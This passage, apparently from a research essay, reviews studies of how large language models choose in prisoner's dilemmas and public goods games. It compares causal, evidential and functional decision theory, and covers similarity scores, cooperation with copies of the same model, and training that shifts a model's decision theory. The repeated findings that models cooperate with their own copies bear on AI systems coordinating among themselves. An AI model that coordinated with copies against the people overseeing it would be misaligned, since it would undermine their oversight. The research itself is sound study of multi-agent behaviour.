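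Neither agent's move can affect the other's in this game, so a CDT agent defects whatever the score, as GPT 5.4 mini did. At 100 percent, it reasoned that defecting was better against either move by the other agent and concluded that both agents would defect. Claude Haiku gave the same argument at 100 percent. At 80 percent, it followed this argument in some answers and in others calculated that cooperating had the higher expected payoff.

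The choices of the six models that switched fit FDT, if the models took the score as an estimate of the match probability *s*. They also fit evidential decision theory (EDT), under which choosing to cooperate is evidence that a similar partner will cooperate too. Concern for the partner is a less likely explanation. Kundu and colleagues had another model search the written reasoning for 17 kinds of justification. Maximising one's own payoff was important at every score, while maximising the total payoff was mostly absent. *Superrationality*, the idea that players in the same position will probably decide alike and should choose accordingly, became more common as the score rose and appeared in up to 96 percent of responses.

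### The similarity equilibrium

Kundu and colleagues describe this behaviour by defining a *similarity equilibrium*, in which all players follow the same strategy and none expects to gain by changing it. Unlike in an ordinary equilibrium, a player considering a change assumes that each other player will make the same change with a probability equal to the similarity between the two of them.

Let *s* be that probability in the donation game. If both players cooperate, each gets *b* - *c*. A player considering defection expects 0 if the other defects too and *b* if the other continues to cooperate. Mutual cooperation is therefore stable when

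$$b - c \ge (1-s)\,b, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad s \ge \frac{c}{b}$$

If both players defect, each gets 0. A player who switches to cooperation would get *b* - *c* with probability *s* and -*c* otherwise, for an average of *sb* - *c*. Mutual defection is therefore stable only when *s* is at most *c/b*. Cooperation is the only similarity equilibrium when *s* is above that threshold, and defection is the only one when *s* is below it.

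This is the condition for an FDT agent to cooperate when there is no causal channel. Kundu and colleagues interpret it as evidential reasoning. They use it to describe what models do and don't claim that an ideal agent should reason this way. At *s* = 0, their similarity equilibrium reduces to the ordinary Nash equilibrium, in which each player treats the others' strategies as fixed. At *s* = 1, the players must adopt whichever shared strategy is best for all of them. Between these extremes, some symmetric games have no similarity equilibrium.

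In the basic game the threshold is 50 percent and the scores come in steps of 10, so a model following the concept should cooperate fully from 60 percent. Some models waited until 70 or 80 percent, possibly because the score doesn't determine what the other agent does when it fails to match. Most answers assumed that it would then defect, as standard game theory recommends. A few assumed that it would do the opposite of what the model did, which makes the score the actual rate of matching and raises the threshold to 75 percent. Claude Haiku made this assumption when it calculated, at 80 percent, that cooperating was worth 1.6 and defecting 1.4. Full cooperation should start at 60 percent under the first assumption and at 80 percent under the second, and these are the lowest and highest scores at which the six models switched.

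Changing the payoffs gives a stronger test. Kundu and colleagues raised the benefit to 5 and then to 10 while keeping the cost at 1, which lowered the thresholds to 20 and 10 percent. Gemini, DeepSeek and Gemma almost always cooperated once the score reached 10 to 30 percent. Claude Haiku cooperated at lower scores than before but still stopped cooperating when the score was very high, and GPT 5.4 mini never cooperated. Multiplying every payoff by 3 or by 10 leaves *c/b* unchanged, and it did not qualitatively change any model's choices. More reasoning also brought Gemini closer to the predicted pattern, and at the highest reasoning setting its switch was very sharp.

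The models did worse with two partners. In a three-player public goods game, a player who contributes loses 0.5 on balance and gives each of the other two 0.5. The threshold is again 50 percent, because at that score an average of one partner will match the contribution, which just offsets the loss. DeepSeek and Gemma contributed at most 42 percent of the time at any score, and Claude Haiku never contributed. Only Gemini contributed at high rates, starting at a score of 60 percent. Kundu and colleagues point out that at a score of 50 percent both partners match only a quarter of the time. A model that considers only this chance will undervalue contributing, since a single matching partner also brings a benefit.

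### Shared reasoning and shared identity

A copy shares the model's name, weights and way of reasoning, and a model might cooperate with copies because of any of these. Cuhel, Za and Panos, in *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents* (2026), tried to distinguish them in a study of seven frontier models and more than 200,000 decisions. They found that models cooperated as much with a stranger as with a copy when the other player's choices were correlated with their own. The models cooperated with copies because they inferred that the other player would choose as they did, not because they were meeting themselves.

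FDT and EDT both predict this result, but loyalty to one's own model does not. The labels "continuation" and "fork" did affect GPT Sol 5.6 in Perrault and Wilder's baseline, where it had no matching decision to infer. Cuhel and colleagues also found that the same instruction to be rational moved different model families in opposite directions, so prompting for rational play doesn't lead every model to use the same theory.

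### Scores based on coin tosses

A similarity score should matter only if it is evidence of how the other agent will choose. Kundu and colleagues tested this by telling the models where the score came from. The sources included published tests of moral judgement, personality and expert knowledge, and the models' own play in the prisoner's dilemma. As controls, they used sequences of coin tosses or die rolls that an outside process generated and assigned to each agent.

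The source of the scores made little difference. Gemini and Claude Haiku cooperated at high scores even when the scores compared random sequences. Only DeepSeek and Gemma recognised these scores as noise, but when the score was 100 percent, DeepSeek still cooperated about 25 percent of the time and Gemma about 67 percent. Once the prompt named any source, Claude Haiku's cooperation rose steadily with the score and no longer collapsed near 100 percent.

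No theory discussed here recommends cooperating because two lists of coin tosses match. The lists are not evidence of how the partner will choose, and they don't depend on any computation the agents share. An FDT agent would ignore them, just as the blue-eyed agent in Soares and Levinstein's example ignores its eye colour. Some of the cooperation in the main experiment may therefore be a response to the word "similar". Gemini, Grok and Qwen 3.5 27B also cooperated in some cases when the prompt said that a score existed but was unavailable.

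Kundu and colleagues then calculated real scores for pairs of five models and let the pairs play. An average payoff of 1 means that everyone defected, and 2 means that everyone cooperated.

| Basis of the score | Average payoff, score from matching answers | Average payoff, score from the models' own judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Moral dilemmas | 1.73 | 1.73 |
| Personality questions | 1.71 | 1.63 |
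| Newcomb-like problems | 1.43 | 1.55 |
| Expert exam questions | 1.02 | 1.62 |

In the last column, each model read the other's answers and explanations and judged how similar the two models were. Their answers to the exam questions seldom matched, but after reading the explanations they judged each other highly similar and cooperated. If a generous judgement raises the score without raising *s*, an FDT agent has no more reason to cooperate than before, and a CDT agent has none whether or not *s* rises.

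### Adding causal incentives

Tewolde and colleagues changed the incentives and did not consider the models' similarity. They had six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT 5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, play each other in four social dilemmas. In repeated play, the continuation probability *d* was 0.8, above the threshold of 0.5, and each model could see the last three rounds. When contracts or mediators were used, the models proposed terms and voted on them before playing.

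The table gives average payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma, where 1 again means mutual defection and 2 means mutual cooperation. The middle column shows results from a simulated population in which models that earned more became more common. The last column combines all four games on a scale from 0 for universal defection to 1 for full cooperation.

| Arrangement | Prisoner's dilemma | After selection | All four games |
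|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.10 | 1.00 | 0.07 |
| Repeated play with one partner | 1.77 | 1.98 | 0.59 |
| New partners who see one's own record | 1.41 | not tested | 0.32 |
| New partners who also see earlier partners' records | 1.36 | not tested | 0.23 |
| Mediator | 1.83 | 2.00 | 0.70 |
| Contract | 1.84 | 2.00 | 0.80 |

Without repeated play, mediators or contracts, the five newer models nearly always defected. This is consistent with both CDT and FDT, because an FDT agent would also defect if it had no reason to think its partner was similar. Adding these arrangements raised cooperation close to the level that either theory would support. In their reasoning, the models mostly cited their own gain and the game's equilibrium. Without the arrangements, selection eliminated GPT-4o, the only model that often cooperated, but it favoured cooperative models once the arrangements made cooperation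 advantageous.

Tewolde and colleagues varied *d* only between 0.7 and 0.9, so their experiment did not test the predicted threshold of 0.5 for repeated play. Cooperation hardly changed across that range, but a CDT agent expecting grim trigger would also have cooperated throughout. A value below the threshold, such as 0.3, would have been more informative.

The results with changing partners fit the causal account poorly. Cooperation rose slightly when *d* was lower, although a shorter future gives an agent less reason to protect its record. Models also cooperated less with partners who had cooperated in the previous round than with partners who had no record. When partners behave this way, a good reputation brings little reward. Tewolde's *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* suggests that some arrangements are easier for models to use. A contract states the new incentives outright,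 whereas an agent relying on records has to interpret its partner's record and work out how future partners will interpret its own. More detailed records produced less cooperation, perhaps because the extra information was clutter.

Games against scripted partners show more directly how models respond to the way they are treated. In *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation*, de Melo, Feng and colleagues (2026) had Claude 4.6 Sonnet, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2 play 20-round games against two scripts. The generous script always rewarded cooperation and often forgave defection. The extortionate script cooperated just enough to encourage the model to cooperate, while making sure the model never came out ahead. The models cooperated in 91.2 percent of rounds with generous partners and 17.7 percent with extortionate ones.

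The difference shows that the models responded strongly to their partners' past behaviour, but not that they chose the causally best reply. Extortion works by making cooperation profitable for the victim, though more profitable for the extortioner, so a CDT agent that recognised the script would have had reason to cooperate with it more often. The models may not have recognised it, or they may have been punishing unfair treatment. In their explanations, they often described their play as tit for tat.

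### The last round

The theories give clearer predictions for a known last round, when the other player can no longer respond. De Melo and colleagues found that in round 20, against generous partners, GPT-5.2 always defected and Claude always cooperated. Gemini always cooperated with partners who had a good reputation, but did so less consistently with those who had a bad one.

A scripted partner does not run the model's decision function or predict its last move, so CDT and FDT both recommend defecting. GPT-5.2 defected. Claude cooperated, which FDT supports only if Claude believed that its partner was reasoning the same way it was. Concern for the partner or a habit of fairness would explain its cooperation more simply.

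A larger study found a similar range. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models against each other, against copies of themselves and against fixed strategies. The prompts announced ten rounds. Across the cooperation games, the three most distinctive models behaved as follows:

| Model | First round | Last round |
|---|---|---|
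| Claude Opus 4.6 | cooperated 99 to 100% of the time | 57% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 87% | 0% |
| GPT-5 Nano | below 3% | below 3% |

Gemini 3 Pro still cooperated more than half the time in round nine. Affonso compares this with the reputation-building in the model by Kreps and colleagues, a strategy available to CDT agents that are unsure about their partner. GPT-5 Nano's constant defection matches backward induction, but it is a poor reply to some of the fixed strategies, because a CDT agent that recognised tit for tat would cooperate until near the end.

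An FDT agent facing its copy would cooperate in round ten, the last round, and Claude Opus 4.6 often did. But the prompt described its partner only as another player, and the results combine games with many kinds of partner. The model's reasoning in that round mentioned fairness and mutual benefit. To test whether similarity also played a part, a researcher could tell the model in some games that its partner is an exact copy and in others that its partner is a fixed program, then compare the final moves.

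### Inferring similarity from past play

A record of past play can reveal both links. It shows how a partner responds to cooperation and defection, which matters to a CDT agent if more rounds remain. It also shows whether the partner tends to make the same choices as the agent reading the record.

In *A game theory for foundation models shows new paths to rational cooperation*, Meulemans, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) found that AI agents planning their moves in simple social dilemmas consistently settled on cooperation, although classical game theory predicts mutual defection. The researchers explain this using the account of embedded agents described earlier, in which an agent treats its own decision to cooperate as evidence that a similar partner will cooperate too.

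Kundu and colleagues gave agents evidence of their similarity in two ways. Some agents had the full history of their games with each other. Others had played separately against the same scripted characters and could compare how each had behaved. When two agents have played only each other and expect to continue, they may cooperate because of their similarity, fear of retaliation, or both. Separate play removes most of this ambiguity. If the agents then meet for a single decision, neither can reward or punish the other, so a CDT agent defects however alike their records are. Cooperation in that decision is consistent with EDT, and also with FDT if the similar behaviour comes from a shared computation.

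### Training against copies

Training can shift a model from one theory towards another. In August 2026, researchers trained Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on dilemmas with b = 2 and c = 1 against copies of itself. In one dilemma, two vendors with the same weights read the same instructions and each chose to "hold" or "slash". The model wrote 16 answers to each prompt, and the researchers scored each answer by its average payoff against the other 15. Training then made answers that scored above the group's average more likely and those below it less likely.

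This method rewards defection even though the players are copies. Suppose 8 of the 16 answers cooperate. Each of these meets 7 other cooperators and scores -0.07 on average, while each defecting answer meets 8 cooperators and scores 1.07. The group's average is 0.5, so training strengthens defection. In a group of *n* answers that includes both moves, a defector outscores a cooperator by

$$c + \frac{b}{n-1}$$

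which is 1.13 here. When all 16 answers cooperate, each scores 1, but so does the group, and training does nothing to reinforce them. Subtracting the group's average removes exactly the benefit that the copies get from choosing alike. What remains is a comparison between one answer and another with the rest of the group held fixed, much like the comparison a CDT agent makes.

The effect went beyond the training games. When the researchers asked which decision theory is correct, the trained model was 3.4 times as likely as the original to choose CDT. When asked 20 times whether cooperating in a twin prisoner's dilemma is irrational, the trained model answered yes 18 times and the original never did. But the change in the model's views depended on how the researchers put the question. The trained model never answered yes when asked instead whether LessWrong, a forum where many users favour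 FDT, recommends irrational behaviour in that dilemma.

One commenter who generally prefers FDT thought it would probably recommend defection in this training too. The scoring rule could explain why. If an agent cares about its score relative to the group, another copy's gain is its own loss, as with the rivals who give each other's payoff a weight of -1. Everyone then gets a relative score of 0 whether all cooperate or all defect, and a copy that answers differently from the others does better if it is the one defecting. An FDT agent pursuing the points named in the prompt would still cooperate with an exact copy. So learning to defect here was not in itself a sign of CDT, although the model's later answers did move towards CDT.

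The researchers also used the benchmark in *A dataset of questions on decision-theoretic reasoning in Newcomb-like problems*, which Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues released in 2024. It includes 130 questions about attitudes, and an answer can agree with EDT, CDT, both or neither. After training, 24 of Kimi's answers had changed from agreeing only with EDT to agreeing only with CDT, and 2 had changed in the opposite direction.

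Without such training, newer models have tended to move away from CDT. Oesterheld and colleagues found that more capable models had attitudes more favourable to EDT, and Anthropic's 2026 evaluation of Claude Opus 4.7 found the same trend. The benchmark does not score FDT separately, but a preference for FDT may explain many of these answers. When the researchers who trained Kimi asked Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol for the correct theory, each chose FDT in all 100 responses. Most of Kimi's answers against CDT also favoured FDT or related theories.

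It is unclear how much ordinary training will push in the opposite direction. The researchers think developers are very unlikely to train models directly on twin dilemmas. Other multi-agent training could create similar pressure on a much larger scale, but it would probably be weaker and noisier, and developers might easily override it.

### Separating the explanations

Even the names of the moves can produce cooperation. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026) studied four older open models in *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*. When asked for an immediate answer, three cooperated in every round of a 50-round prisoner's dilemma. The pattern disappeared when neutral labels replaced the words "Cooperate" and "Defect", although the payoffs were the same.

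Kundu et al. and Tewolde et al. avoided this problem by using neutral labels, but the description of the partner can have a similar effect. When Kundu et al. replaced "similar" with "different" and reversed the percentages, so that "80 percent similar" became "20 percent different", Gemma stopped cooperating unless the difference was 0, and Claude Haiku defected at every score. CDT and FDT both treat the two descriptions as equivalent.

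Varying both links in the same game would help to separate a response to the wording from a response to the incentives. A researcher could tell the model that its partner will read and copy its move with probability *k*, and otherwise has a probability *s* of reaching the same decision by the same computation. With b = 2 and c = 1, the theories predict these switching points:

| Chance of copying, k | CDT agent cooperates | FDT agent cooperates |
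|---|---|---|
| 0 | never | when s is above 0.5 |
| 0.3 | never | when s is above 0.29 |
| 0.45 | never | when s is above 0.09 |
| 0.6 | at any s | at any s |

A model that responds only to the word "similar" would switch at the same similarity score in every row, while one that combines the two links as FDT does would switch at lower scores as copying became more likely.

This test would still not distinguish FDT from EDT, which give the same recommendations in all these cases. The sequential game described earlier does distinguish them, because only an FDT agent returns a favour from a copy that has forecast its reply. The researcher would also need a control in which the first mover could not forecast the reply. A model that also returns the favour in the control probably has some other motive, such as concern for its partner or a norm of fairness.
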